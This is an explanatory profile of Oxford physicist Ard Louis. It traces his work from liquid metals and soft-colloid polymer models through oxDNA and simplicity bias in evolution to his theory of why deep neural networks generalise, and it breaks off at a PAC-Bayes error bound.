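# Ard Louis: an Oxford physicist's path from soft matter to the theory of deep learning

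## Education, early research and the move to Oxford

Ard Louis is a Dutch theoretical physicist and a professor in the Rudolf Peierls Centre for Theoretical Physics at the University of Oxford. He began in soft matter, the study of materials that ordinary thermal motion easily deforms or rearranges, such as polymers, colloids and gels. He later took up biology, particularly how a genotype (an organism's genetic sequence) gives rise to a phenotype (a physical trait, such as the folded shape of a molecule).

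Since 2018 he has also worked on neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat", through a long series of simple calculations. Its parameters are the numbers that determine the result of each calculation, and training adjusts them until the outputs match a set of known examples. Louis wants to know why neural networks generalise so well, that is, why they predict accurately on data that wasn't used in training.

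Louis grew up in Gabon, in Central Africa. He took his first degree at Utrecht University in the Netherlands and his doctorate at Cornell University, where he worked with Neil Ashcroft, a theorist of metals. His doctoral thesis dates from 1997. By July 1999 he was in the Department of Chemistry at Cambridge, where he worked with Jean-Pierre Hansen, co-author of a standard textbook on the theory of liquids. Louis taught theoretical chemistry there and was director of studies in Natural Sciences at Hughes Hall, a Cambridge college. From 2002 to 2010 he held a Royal Society University Research Fellowship, a long-term award that lets early-career scientists pursue independent research. He held it first at Cambridge and then at Oxford.

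Louis probably moved from Cambridge to Oxford in or around 2006. His biographies don't date the move, but an overview he wrote with Hansen in 2005 and a long paper of 2006 both give his address as Cambridge. *Reversible self-assembly of patchy particles into monodisperse icosahedral clusters*, a paper of about 2007 by Wilber, Doye, Louis and colleagues, lists him in Theoretical Physics at Oxford. There he became a reader, the rank below professor, and director of graduate studies in theoretical physics. It is less clear when he became a professor. *Ard Louis*, an undated biography on the website of the Forum of Christian Leaders, still describes him as a reader, and it must date from 2010 or later because it describes the Royal Society fellowship as past.

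### Mixtures and liquid metals

Much of Louis's early work relies on a method for simplifying systems with two kinds of particle. The method averages over all the possible arrangements of one kind and works out the forces that then appear to act on the other. Physicists call the result an effective potential. A potential gives the energy of two particles at each distance, and its slope gives the force between them. The method is a form of coarse-graining, which means replacing a detailed model with a simpler one that has fewer moving parts but keeps the behaviour of interest.

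Frenkel and Louis (1992), in *Phase separation in binary hard-core mixtures*, did the averaging exactly for particles on a lattice that interact only by excluding one another. Ten years later, in *Beware of density dependent pair potentials*, Louis worked through a close relative of that model. Large squares sit on the sites of a grid and small ones on the links between sites. A lone large square blocks four links. Two large squares side by side block seven, not eight, because they share one. The freed link gives the small particles more possible arrangements, and so higher entropy. The large squares therefore behave as if they attracted one another, although the rules contain no attraction. Averaging over the small particles leaves the Ising model, a textbook model of magnetism whose behaviour physicists already knew. Frenkel and Louis used a mapping of this kind to prove that entropy alone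 drives their mixture to separate into two phases.

At Cornell, the second kind of particle was the electron. A liquid metal consists of ions, which are atoms that have lost their outer electrons, surrounded by those electrons. The effective force between ions depends on how the electrons rearrange around each ion. The usual shortcut, linear response, assumes that the rearrangement is proportional to the ion's pull. This should be accurate only when the pull is weak, and an ion's pull is not weak. Yet the shortcut had long been good enough to account for changes of crystal structure in metals, which depend on energies about a thousand times smaller than those between bare ions.

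Louis and Ashcroft offered an explanation in *Extending Linear Response* in 1998. They compared the response up to second order with an essentially exact calculation for a single ion, and found that each neglected correction is small compared with the one before it, rather than the corrections being large and cancelling. An ion's pull, broken down by wavelength, passes through zero at a wavelength set by the size of the ion's core. The electrons' second-order response peaks at a wavelength set by their density. In most metals these two wavelengths are close, so the pull nearly vanishes where the electrons would have responded most, which keeps the corrections small. When the wavelengths matched exactly, the largest second-order correction was about a tenth of its value for hydrogen. Hydrogen's ion is a bare proton, with no core and hence no such zero, so the shortcut can fail badly there.

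Louis and Ashcroft then combined linear response for the electrons with a model of the ions as hard spheres. Their results agreed closely with full quantum-mechanical simulations of liquid magnesium and bismuth, with no parameters fitted to the simulations. They also proposed an experiment comparing X-ray and neutron scattering from liquid metals. X-rays scatter from electrons and neutrons from nuclei, so the two measured structures should differ slightly, by as much as 7% in beryllium.

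The thesis, *Quantum Dissipation from Phonons; Metallic Hydrogen; Electron-Ion Mixtures*, also has chapters on how fluid hydrogen becomes a metal and on atoms that tunnel from the tip of a microscope. Louis continued the work on metals for a while at Cambridge. Anta and Louis (2000) extended it to eight metals in *Probing ion-ion and electron-ion correlations in liquid metals*.

### Polymer coils as soft particles

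In his work with Hansen, Louis averaged over the segments of a polymer, a long chain that in solution curls into a loose, constantly changing coil. Experimenters at the time were studying mixtures of these coils with colloidal particles, and theory lagged behind. Theorists could treat each colloidal particle as one hard sphere, but each polymer had hundreds of segments, no two of which could occupy the same place. In *Polymer solutions*, Hansen, Addison and Louis later described the obstacle as partly a "cultural divide". Polymer theorists thought in terms of fields and scaling laws, while theorists of simple liquids thought in terms of particles and the forces between pairs of them. The Cambridge group wanted to describe polymers as the liquid theorists would, using particles and pair forces.

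Louis, Bolhuis and colleagues replaced each polymer coil with a single particle at its centre of mass. The particle has to be soft because coils can pass through one another, hence the name "soft colloid". The physical chemists Paul Flory and William Krigbaum had tried something similar decades earlier, but in their approximate theory the repulsion between two coils grew with the length of the chains. Later work showed that for long chains it does not. *Can Polymer Coils be modeled as "Soft Colloids"?*, published in 2000, derived the force from the detailed model instead of guessing it.

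They began by simulating the full model, in which chains of 100 or 500 segments sat on a cubic lattice and no two segments could occupy the same site. They put between 50 and 500 of the longer chains in a box 120 sites on a side. The concentrations went up to about five times the overlap concentration, the point at which the coiled chains would just fill the available space.

From these simulations they extracted the pair distribution function $g(r)$, which measures how often two centres of mass lie a distance $r$ apart, relative to a random scatter. For hard spheres $g(r)$ is zero at short distances, but for these coils it stayed above zero down to $r=0$, so the centres of two coils can coincide.

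The next step was to work backwards from $g(r)$ to the potential $v(r)$ that would produce it. At any one density there is only one such potential, by a theorem from the 1970s. To find it, Louis and colleagues used an approximation from the theory of liquids, the hypernetted-chain equation:

$$\frac{v(r)}{k_BT} = -\ln g(r) + \left[g(r) - 1\right] - c(r)$$

Here $k_BT$ is the typical energy of thermal motion. The logarithm alone would be enough if the two coils interacted only with each other. The remaining terms correct for the effect of the surrounding coils. The direct correlation function, $c(r)$, follows from $g(r)$ by a standard relation.

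The resulting potential was a gentle hump about as wide as a coil. In the dilute limit it is close to a Gaussian curve, with a height that Hansen and colleagues put at about 1.8 $k_BT$ in 2005, so thermal motion pushes coils through each other quite easily. Luckily, the hump also changed little with concentration, so a potential derived at one average concentration could still be used where the local concentration varied, for example near a wall.

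Louis and colleagues ran three checks against the full model, and they are not equally demanding.

| Situation | Soft particles compared with the full model | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk solution | Same $g(r)$, within statistical error | not given |
| One hard wall | Adsorption at the wall within 1% | at least 10 times |
| Two parallel walls | Good agreement on the attraction between the walls, plus a small false barrier | at least 100 times |

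The first two results are partly built in, because the potentials were derived from the same distributions they then reproduced. These results test the method of working backwards from distributions to potentials. The slit between two walls is a stronger test, because no data from the slit went into the potentials. Polymers that do not fit into a narrow gap leave it empty, and the polymers outside then push the walls together, much as the small squares push the large ones together on the grid. The soft particles gave the right strength for this attraction at contact, while the older approximations, which ignore the repulsion between polymers, were far off in both strength and range. The false barrier came from assuming that the effects of the two walls simply add up.

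By 2005 the group had used the method to calculate when mixtures of colloids and polymers separate, and the results agreed very well with experiments on interacting polymers. The simplification has no benefit in a melt, because the chains fill all the space and a coil no longer behaves as one particle.

### When effective potentials mislead

The potential between coils changes slightly with density, and in *Beware of density dependent pair potentials* Louis showed how much trouble this can cause. Textbooks give two ways to calculate the pressure from a potential. The compressibility route adds up contributions from zero density to the present one, while the virial route uses only the forces at the present density. If the potential does not depend on density and the calculation is exact, the two routes give the same pressure.

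Louis took a Gaussian repulsion whose strength rises in a straight line with density $\rho$, as $\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1\rho$. With $Z$ for the pressure relative to that of an ideal gas, the two routes give, to a good approximation when the repulsion is weak or the density high,

$$Z_{\text{comp}} = 1 + \pi^{3/2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon_0\rho + \tfrac{1}{3}\epsilon_1\rho^2\right)$$

$$Z_{\text{virial}} = 1 + \pi^{3/2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon_0\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon_1\rho^2\right)$$

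The last terms differ, a third against a half, because only the first route accounts for the weaker repulsion at lower densities. Theorists of liquid metals had a standard correction to the virial route for this situation, but in Louis's example it made the disagreement worse.

The error comes from treating the effective pair potential as a real force. When three coils are close together, their interaction is not just the sum of three pair interactions, and a pair potential can account for the difference only on average. Averaging in different ways gives different potentials. One reproduces the structure of the liquid and another its energy, and when the three-body forces are weak and the density is low, the two potentials' corrections to the bare pair force differ by a factor of three. No single pair potential reproduces every property of the liquid. Louis called this a problem of representability,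 as distinct from the more familiar problem of transferability, where a potential derived at one density fails at another.

For polymers the error is modest. The potential derived from $g(r)$ gives the right pressure by the compressibility route. In the simple virial equation at high concentration, it gives a pressure that grows with density at the right rate but is about 15% too high. Ignoring many-coil effects altogether is worse, because the pressure then grows at the wrong rate. Louis acknowledged that a single compromise potential works very well for liquid argon, but still concluded that "the naive consumer of effective pair potentials should beware". He pointed out in *No free lunch for effective potentials* (2010), a comment for a chemistry conference, that water is a harder case. A simple pair potential can reproduce water's $g(r)$ very well but do poorly on both the energy and the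 virial pressure.

Simulating how colloids move is harder still. A colloidal sphere a micrometre across displaces about ten billion water molecules and takes about a second to drift its own width, whereas a simulation of the molecules has to follow events that last $10^{-15}$ seconds. In *Hydrodynamic interactions and Brownian forces in colloidal suspensions*, Padding and Louis therefore replaced the water with point particles that move freely and, at intervals, exchange momentum with others in the same small cell. Each exchange conserves momentum and energy, so the simulation reproduces the correct large-scale flow. It also brings time scales closer together than they are in nature, so one has to check that they stay in the right order and far enough apart for the process under study. Padding and Louis warned that the point particles are a device for solving the equations of flow and should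 not be thought of as little clumps of water.

### The Sam Edwards Medal

In 2025 the Institute of Physics, the professional body for physicists in Britain and Ireland, gave Louis its Sam Edwards Medal and Prize for his models of soft matter and biological physics. Edwards helped found the field-theory approach to polymers, which put him on the other side of Hansen's cultural divide. Frenkel, the 1992 co-author, is an earlier winner, as Novus Light reported.

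In *Professor Louis awarded IOP Sam Edwards Medal*, the University of Oxford credited Louis with the soft colloid picture and with clarifying the foundations of effective potentials. It also listed oxDNA, a simplified DNA model he developed with collaborators, and his studies of genotypes and phenotypes in evolution. Neither the citation nor the announcement mentions neural networks, though his Oxford profile includes deep learning among his research interests.

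## Self-assembly, evolution and the bias towards simple shapes

Louis became interested in biological machines after seeing an animation of the bacterial flagellar motor, the rotary machine that turns a bacterium's tail, assembling from its protein parts. The Japanese researcher Keiichi Namba had paid roughly $100,000 for the animation, which Louis recalled in *Does Nature Prefer Symmetry?*, an interview on the Beauty at Work podcast. The motor's proteins drift around in the cell and stick to one another without an outside builder, a process physicists call self-assembly. Louis compared it to shaking a box of Lego bricks and glue and taking out a finished train. A real box would yield junk, because bricks can stick together in far more useless ways than useful ones, and Louis wanted to know how proteins avoid this.

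### Particles that form shells

Louis started with virus shells. A host cell makes a virus's shell proteins in large numbers, and they have to assemble correctly, without help, for the virus to spread. Wilber and colleagues simulated a much simpler version, with spheres in place of proteins. Each sphere had five sticky patches pointing to where its neighbours would sit in a hollow shell of twelve spheres. The spheres started in disorder and moved in small random steps. Under the best conditions the yield of complete shells was 88%, and longer runs raised it as high as 98%. Louis remembers a student bouncing into his office to say that it had worked.

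The shells assemble well only in a fairly narrow range of conditions. If the patches are too wide, the spheres bind in the wrong directions and condense into droplets. If they are too narrow, the spheres rarely line up properly and get stuck in stringy tangles. At high temperatures the shells break apart, and at low temperatures wrong bonds never break. Assembly works when the bonds, unlike glue, are weak enough for thermal motion to undo errors. Placing the patches slightly wrong did little harm, up to a threshold. The model is too crude to describe real shell proteins. *Monodisperse self-assembly in a model with protein-like interactions* (2009) brought it a little closer to them by also restricting how two bound particles can twist relative to each other.

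### oxDNA

DNA is a convenient material for designing structures that assemble themselves. Two strands bind strongly only if their sequences match, A with T and C with G, so a designer can choose sequences that make a set of strands fold into a cage or a sheet. The assembly process is hard to observe in experiments, and in 2010, simulations that tracked every atom could follow a helix of 10 to 20 base pairs for only about a microsecond. Thomas Ouldridge, Louis and the Oxford chemist Jonathan Doye therefore built a coarse-grained model, later named oxDNA.

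In *Structural, mechanical and thermodynamic properties of a coarse-grained DNA model* (2010), Ouldridge, Louis and Doye treated each nucleotide, the unit that carries one letter of the sequence, as a single rigid body. A spring joins neighbours along the strand. Other forces keep nucleotides from overlapping, make bases stack, and bind matching bases across the two strands. The double helix forms largely because bases stack most stably 3.4 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) but the springs between them are about 6.4 ångströms long, so the strand has to twist to fit both lengths. An extra term makes the twist right-handed, as in real DNA.

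The model leaves out the water and the individual salt ions. The original version also worked at only one salt concentration, gave A–T and C–G pairs the same strength, and did not distinguish between the wide and narrow grooves of the helix. *A primer on the oxDNA model of DNA* (Sengar, Ouldridge and colleagues, 2021) describes later versions that restored much of this detail, and a companion model for RNA, oxRNA. A further version, oxDNA3, was added to the simulation package LAMMPS in March 2026 (LAMMPS, *pair oxdna3*).

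For polymer coils, Louis had derived the forces from a more detailed model. For DNA, he and his colleagues adjusted the forces until the model matched measurements such as the melting temperature, at which two strands separate. They did this partly because of the representability problem from his earlier work, since forces fitted to DNA's structure might not have given the right melting temperatures. Ouldridge's team did the fitting by hand, and according to *Fitting Coarse-Grained Models to Macroscopic Experimental Data via Automatic Differentiation* (2024), there is no record of exactly which properties they fitted and which they kept back as tests. So it is hard to tell how much of the original model's agreement with experiment was prediction rather than fitting.

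Even so, hundreds of laboratories in universities and companies use oxDNA to test designs before making them, according to the University of Oxford. *How We Simulate DNA Origami*, by Haggenmueller, Matthies and colleagues (2025), is a guide to using it on DNA origami, in which short strands fold a long one into shape. In *Acoustically seeded fabrication of a DNA tesseract into a conductive wire*, researchers used oxDNA to follow their structures for 50 to 100 microseconds. Researchers used the RNA version in *Genetic encoding and expression of RNA origami cytoskeletons in synthetic cells*, which produced an internal scaffold for artificial cells.

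### The arrival of the frequent

People choose the sequences in DNA nanotechnology and the patches in a simulation. In evolution, parts that assemble have to arise through random mutation, and Louis thought this was stranger than the assembly itself. Mutations change the genotype, while natural selection acts on the phenotype. The genotype–phenotype map is the rule that connects genotype to phenotype.

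RNA is a good test case because a computer can quickly predict a sequence's secondary structure, the pattern of which letters pair up when the molecule folds. There are about 1.1 trillion RNA sequences 20 letters long, and they fold into only 11,219 structures. Most of the sequences fold into a small fraction of these structures.

Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, worked out what this unevenness does to evolution. Consider a population in which everyone has shape $q$, and let $\phi_{pq}$ be the chance that a single mutation turns it into shape $p$. With $N$ individuals, $L$ letters each and a mutation rate of $\mu$ per letter, about $NL\mu$ mutations occur per generation. The median time until $p$ first appears is then

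$$T_p \approx \frac{\ln 2}{N L \mu\,\phi_{pq}}$$

This holds for a population with many different genotypes. When nearly everyone has the same genotype, the search usually takes longer, but the time still varies as $1/\phi_{pq}$. For most shapes within reach, $\phi_{pq}$ is roughly proportional to the share of all genotypes that produce $p$. Some common shapes are exceptions, because no single mutation produces them from any genotype of the starting shape.

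In a simulation of 100 RNA molecules, each 20 letters long, the most frequent shapes appeared after about a thousand generations. After two billion generations, over 42% of the shapes that single mutations could reach had not appeared. Schaper and Louis estimated that finding them all would take more than $10^{13}$ generations, about ten billion times as long as the most frequent shapes took to appear.

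They then had two shapes compete, both fitter than the one the population started with. Mutations led to one of them about 45 times as often as to the other (the values of $\phi_{pq}$ were 0.067 and 0.0015). The shape that arose more often usually took over the population, even when the other was much fitter. The phrase "arrival of the frequent" plays on the botanist Hugo de Vries's remark that natural selection explains the survival of the fittest but not their arrival.

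Biologists already knew a related effect, the "survival of the flattest". At high mutation rates, a shape with many genotypes does well because its mutated offspring tend to keep the shape. That effect requires the two shapes to compete, whereas the arrival of the frequent also operates when the rarer shape never appears and selection cannot act on it. The arrival of the frequent depends on time being short, because the fitter shape does appear if the environment stays the same for long enough or mutations are common enough, as it regularly did in the two-shape simulations at high mutation rates.

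### Why simple shapes are frequent

We can't tell from this which shapes will be frequent. Louis, Kamaludin (Kamal) Dingle and Chico Camargo found an answer using algorithmic information theory, a branch of theoretical computer science.

Suppose a monkey types at random on a keyboard with $M$ keys. The probability of typing a particular string of 1,000 digits, such as 01 repeated 500 times, is $1/M^{1000}$. Now suppose a computer runs whatever the monkey types. The program `print "01" 500 times;` has 21 characters and produces the same string, so the probability is at least $1/M^{21}$. A string with no pattern is no more likely with the computer, because no program much shorter than the string will produce it.

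The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$. If programs are random strings of bits, the shortest one comes up with probability $2^{-K(x)}$, so the total probability $P(x)$ of getting $x$ can't be lower than that. Leonid Levin proved in the 1970s that it can't be much higher either. This two-sided result is the coding theorem:

$$2^{-K(x)} \le P(x) \le 2^{-K(x)+O(1)}$$

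The $O(1)$ term is a constant that doesn't depend on $x$, and nobody knows its size. The theorem is about universal computers, which can run any program, and a folding RNA molecule is not one. No procedure can calculate $K(x)$ for every $x$.

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, kept the upper half of the theorem. Their argument starts from a map $f$ with a finite list of possible inputs. A short program can feed every input to the map and tabulate how often each output occurs. It can then assign each output a code word, giving the common outputs short words, as Morse code does with common letters. A standard method gives $x$ a word of about $\log_2(1/P(x))$ bits. The word and the program together are one way of specifying $x$, and the shortest way can't be longer. So, given the map, $K(x)$ is at most $\log_2(1/P(x))$ plus a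 constant, which rearranges to

$$P(x) \le 2^{-K(x|f,n)+O(1)}$$

where $K(x|f,n)$ is the complexity of $x$ for someone who already has the map $f$ and the input size $n$. If the map itself is simple, having it hardly helps, and ordinary $K(x)$ will do. The rules of RNA folding are like this, since they are the same however long the molecule is.

The last step is an assumption. Dingle and colleagues replaced $K(x)$ with an estimate $\tilde K(x)$ from a compression algorithm, which counts the distinct patterns in a string, and let two constants absorb the unknown terms:

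$$P(x) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(x)-b}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ depend on the map but not on the output. The slope $a$ is roughly the base-2 logarithm of the number of outputs, divided by the largest complexity among them. For RNA of 55 letters, with about $10^{13}$ possible structures, $a$ came to 0.32. A small sample gave $b = 3.2$.

With these values, the probability ceiling for a structure of complexity 50 is $2^{-(0.32\times50+3.2)} = 2^{-19.2}$, or about one random sequence in 600,000. At complexity 100 the ceiling is $2^{-35.2}$, about one in 39 billion, which is lower by a factor of 65,000. Louis says in interviews that each extra bit of information halves the probability. That corresponds to $a=1$, but for this RNA, halving the ceiling takes about three extra bits of estimated complexity.

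The formula sets only an upper limit on a structure's probability, and many simple structures fall far below it. On a universal computer, the short program for a simple output is itself one of the possible inputs, so the output is guaranteed a decent share of the probability. RNA sequences can't encode arbitrary programs, so simple RNA structures have no such guarantee. Still, most random sequences fold into structures fairly close to the limit, because more than half of all sequences fold into fewer than 0.1% of the structures. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2020) found that the outputs far below the limit come from unusually simple inputs. Most inputs are complex, so these outputs can't account for much of the total probability.

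The bound also held for models of the daily biological clock, plant growth and financial trading. Dingle and colleagues also looked for a failure and found one in a grid of random plus and minus ones that turns one string of bits into another. A few outputs were again far more common than the rest, but they were no simpler. The grid contains so much random detail that the map is not simple. When the researchers built grids from a simple repeating rule, the preference for simple outputs came back. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, from 2024, still treats it as an open question which systems will show the bias.

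Dingle was the first author of the 2018 paper. His earlier work on RNA with Schaper and Louis had supplied the count of structures that determined the slope. Camargo's contribution to the paper is less clear. Both also worked on the symmetry study that followed. By then Dingle was at the Gulf University for Science and Technology in Kuwait, and Camargo was in computer science at the University of Exeter. The bound later led the group to study neural networks.

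### Symmetry in proteins and RNA

A symmetric object has a short description, because it is enough to describe one part and how to repeat it. If mutation favours short descriptions, it should produce symmetric forms more often than their share of the possible forms would suggest. In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022; preprint 2021) tested this on 34,287 protein complexes from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures. They measured each complex's complexity by the number of different kinds of contact between its proteins. Among complexes of six proteins, the common ones had few kinds of contact and high symmetry, although most conceivable arrangements of six proteins have little symmetry.

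Selection might have favoured the symmetric complexes in the archive, so Johnston and colleagues also ran evolution in a model where they controlled selection. In this model, square tiles with sticky edges assemble into flat shapes called polyominoes, and a string of bits specifies which edges stick. Any shape of exactly 16 squares had the maximum fitness. There are 13,079,255 of these, and only 17 look the same after a quarter turn, yet those 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the population. Selection explains the size of the winning shapes but not their symmetry, since all 16-square shapes were equally fit.

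The graph of frequency against complexity looked much the same for the polyominoes as for the real proteins. Johnston and colleagues attributed the closeness of the match partly to chance, which seems right, since the model is made of flat squares.

The comparison is more direct in RNA, because one can fold random sequences and see which structures arise without selection. About three million structures are possible for RNA of 30 letters, and a database of natural RNA contained 17,603 of them, mostly simple ones. A structure's frequency in the database correlated with its frequency among random sequences (0.71, where 1 is a perfect correlation). For RNA of 100 letters the correlation was 0.92, but this was based on fewer than 20 broad classes of shape. Databases are an imperfect sample of nature, because they hold what biologists have chosen to collect. Johnston and colleagues argued that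 this was unlikely to explain the pattern, because it persisted across databases, RNA lengths and prediction methods.

Their last example was a model of the cell cycle in yeast, with 156 adjustable parameters. Random settings mostly produced simple patterns of change over time, and the natural pattern was both the simplest and the most common. This is weaker evidence than the RNA example, because every setting was between a quarter and twice its natural value, which may have made the natural pattern more likely to appear.

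### The case for selection

Symmetry is usually explained by its usefulness. *Lessons from nature*, a 2026 article on posture and balance, gives the standard examples: a body with matching left and right sides helps an animal swim or walk in one direction, and a radial body suits an animal that floats with the current. On this view, many shapes arose and the symmetric ones did best.

In the Beauty at Work interview, Louis replied that the symmetric shape appears first, and evolution keeps it as long as it is good enough for the job. The asymmetric alternatives may be just as good or better, but they arrive too late or not at all. He even said that this explains the patterns without any need to worry about natural selection. According to the published paper, however, selection still plays a role in natural RNA. Louis also granted in the interview that the idea is radical and needs extraordinary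 evidence, and that biologists have good reason to distrust such theoretical arguments because so many have failed.

The examples that support the usefulness explanation are whole animals, while the evidence for simplicity bias is strongest for molecules. In a published comment, Sebastian Ocklenburg and Annakatrin Mundorf asked about larger structures such as brains, where asymmetry seems to be an advantage. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues saw no reason to disagree in *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022). So that their view could be tested at larger scales, they predicted that early forms in a lineage should be simpler than later ones and that random mutations should tend to make forms simpler. They cited studies of mammals' teeth and the leaves of flowering plants that fit these predictions. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reported in 2024 that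 the bias also appears in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, branching figures that a computer grows from a few numerical "genes". But clear evidence from real developing organisms will be harder to get, according to the paper, because the data are scarcer. Johnston and colleagues accept that the bias may be weak for traits that depend on many genes, each with a small effect.

### Science and religion

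Louis is a Christian and has often spoken in public about evolution and faith. He has been an associate of the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion in Cambridge and international secretary of Christians in Science. He has also written for the BioLogos Foundation, an American organisation that presents evolution as compatible with Christianity, and was on its board in 2011. He opposes intelligent design, the claim that some features of living things are better explained by a designer than by an undirected process. The Discovery Institute, the movement's main organisation, has criticised him for this. After Louis debated the intelligent design advocate Stephen Meyer in 2014, the institute published an article by David Klinghoffer, asking in the headline whether "intellectual passivity" was the responsible choice. Louis brought his research into the argument in a lecture at Emmanuel College,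 Cambridge, in May 2025, which the Faraday Institute's *Evolution, Algorithms and Convergence* (2025) summarises. Separate lineages often evolve similar forms, which seems impossible given how many DNA sequences are possible. One copy of every sequence just 125 base pairs long would outweigh the observable universe. Louis proposed that random mutations favour simple forms, as random typing does on a computer. He argued that this bias undermines a core argument for intelligent design and may also point to "deeper structures in biology".

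## How the group came to study neural networks

Physicists learn early to distrust a model with many adjustable parameters, often through a story about Enrico Fermi. In the spring of 1953 the theorist Freeman Dyson, then at Cornell, took a bus to Chicago to show Fermi his group's calculations of how particles called mesons scatter off protons. The results agreed well with Fermi's measurements. Fermi asked how many arbitrary parameters Dyson had used, and Dyson said four. As Dyson (2004) recalled in *A meeting with Enrico Fermi*, Fermi then quoted the mathematician John von Neumann, "with four parameters I can fit an elephant", and added that a fifth would make it wiggle its trunk. Fermi had already raised a more basic objection, that the theory had neither a clear physical picture nor consistent mathematics behind it. He was right, because the theory left out quarks, which nobody yet knew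 about.

Louis retells the story in the University of Oxford's *Deep neural networks and Occam's razor*. A curve with enough adjustable numbers, or parameters, can pass through every measured point, but it usually swings between them and predicts new points badly. In the abstract of his seminar *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Louis wrote that students learn early that having more parameters than data points is "a terrible idea".

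Neural networks are usually overparameterised, meaning they have many more parameters than training examples, yet they still generalise to new data. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that networks are flexible enough to learn random image labels without a single error. A network that can do this could also memorise correct labels and then fail on every new image, so something must steer it towards solutions that generalise. Many researchers suspected the standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the error on random batches of data. Louis and his students instead studied what networks compute before any training.

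### From genotypes to parameters

In the Beauty at Work interview, Louis described his work on neural networks as a continuation of his work on evolution, saying that the mathematical ideas he had developed for evolution "actually also work for these neural networks". The publication dates fit this account. His paper on simplicity bias with Dingle and Camargo came out in 2018, and the first preprint on neural networks followed on 22 May of that year. By February 2019, the University of Oxford's podcast site carried his lecture *Why the world is simple* (Louis, 2019), in which he applied the coding theorem to both evolution and neural networks. That October, *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* tested the same bounds on RNA and on a perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network.

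Guillermo Valle-Pérez, a doctoral student at Oxford, was the first author of the preprint. Camargo was the second, so two of the three authors had just worked on the evolutionary version. It is not clear which of them first thought of applying it to networks. Valle-Pérez kept working on the theory of neural networks and also took up other topics. The bibliography *Guillermo Valle Pérez* includes a 2021 paper on generating dance, and ML Anthology's *Valle-Perez, Guillermo* lists a 2022 paper, with Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and others, on language bias in image classification.

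Ideas from evolution carry over to neural networks because both subjects involve a map from a long list of settings to an outcome. In a network, the settings are the parameters, and the outcome is the function that gives the network's answer to every possible input. This map is called the parameter–function map.

| Evolution | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Genotype | Parameters |
| Phenotype | Function |
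| Genotype–phenotype map | Parameter–function map |
| Random mutation | Random initial parameters |
| Share of genotypes that give a phenotype | Probability that random parameters give a function |

Researchers call the full set of probabilities in the bottom right-hand corner the prior over functions, where "prior" means before the network has seen any data.

The comparison with evolution no longer holds once training starts. Mutations occur regardless of whether they are useful, which is largely why the common shapes prevailed in the RNA simulations. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeatedly changes each parameter in the direction that should reduce the error, so training could in principle go directly to a rare function, however common the simple ones are.

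The standard of success also differs between the two subjects. A simple molecular shape only has to appear and work well enough, whereas a network's function has to give correct answers on new data. A bias towards simple functions helps with this only if the correct function is fairly simple.

### A network with seven inputs

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis began with a network small enough to sample. They presented the final version in 2019 at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. The network takes seven binary digits, so it has $2^7 = 128$ possible inputs, and it answers each with 0 or 1. A function is one complete set of 128 answers, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, or about $3.4\times10^{38}$. Listing the answers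 in order turns any function into a string of 128 digits, and a compression algorithm can estimate its complexity.

The network had two layers of 40 units each between its inputs and its single output, and about 2,000 parameters. It could compute almost any of the possible functions. The researchers picked 1,000 of them at random and trained the network to reproduce them, which it did perfectly in every case.

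They then drew random parameters 100 million times and recorded the resulting functions. Some functions came up repeatedly, which would almost certainly not have happened if every function were equally likely. The functions' probabilities varied over many orders of magnitude, and the common ones were all simple.

An early version of the paper fitted the ceiling formula from the work on evolution, $P \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K - b}$, to these results. The slope $a$ was about 0.38, close to the 0.32 for RNA, and $b$ was about zero. The function that always answers 0 has an estimated complexity of 7, which gives a ceiling of $2^{-0.38\times7}$, or about one in six. At complexity 49, the ceiling is about one in 400,000. The same pattern appeared with other measures of complexity, such as the length of the shortest logical expression for the function, and with other ways of drawing the random parameters.

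Valle-Pérez and colleagues had expected this, because the ceiling applies to simple maps, and the parameter–function map can be described briefly as putting the parameters into the network and running every input through it. With $n$ inputs, the length of that description grows only as the logarithm of $n$, while writing out a typical function takes $2^n$ digits. The theory also requires that the map not mainly produce outputs like the digits of $\pi$, which look random to a compression algorithm but come from a short program. The researchers called this the least understood of their conditions, though they could point out that no function in their sample was both complex and common.

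To see whether the bias helps with learning, they trained the network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested it on the other 64. SGD often failed to fit the more complex functions, so they used a variant, advSGD, that more often picks examples the network gets wrong. They compared the network with an unbiased learner, which chooses at random among all the functions that fit the training data. There are $2^{64}$ of these, one for every possible set of answers to the other 64 inputs, so the unbiased learner is guessing on those inputs and gets about half of them wrong.

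The network made far fewer errors than the unbiased learner when the target function was simple. Its advantage shrank as the target became more complex, and on random functions it did no better, or even worse. This is unavoidable, because no learning method can beat another on average over all possible functions. The network's bias toward simple functions helps because the problems people give to networks are far from random.

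### A bound on the error

Real images are too large for this kind of counting, so Valle-Pérez and colleagues turned to a theorem that David McAllester proved in 1998. It belongs to PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Let $m$ be the number of training examples, and let $P(U)$ be the probability that a network with random parameters gets all their labels right. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of examples, the expected error $\epsilon$ on new data satisfies

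$$\epsilon \le \frac{1}{m}\Bigl(-\ln P(U) + 2\ln m + 1 - \ln\delta\Bigr)$$

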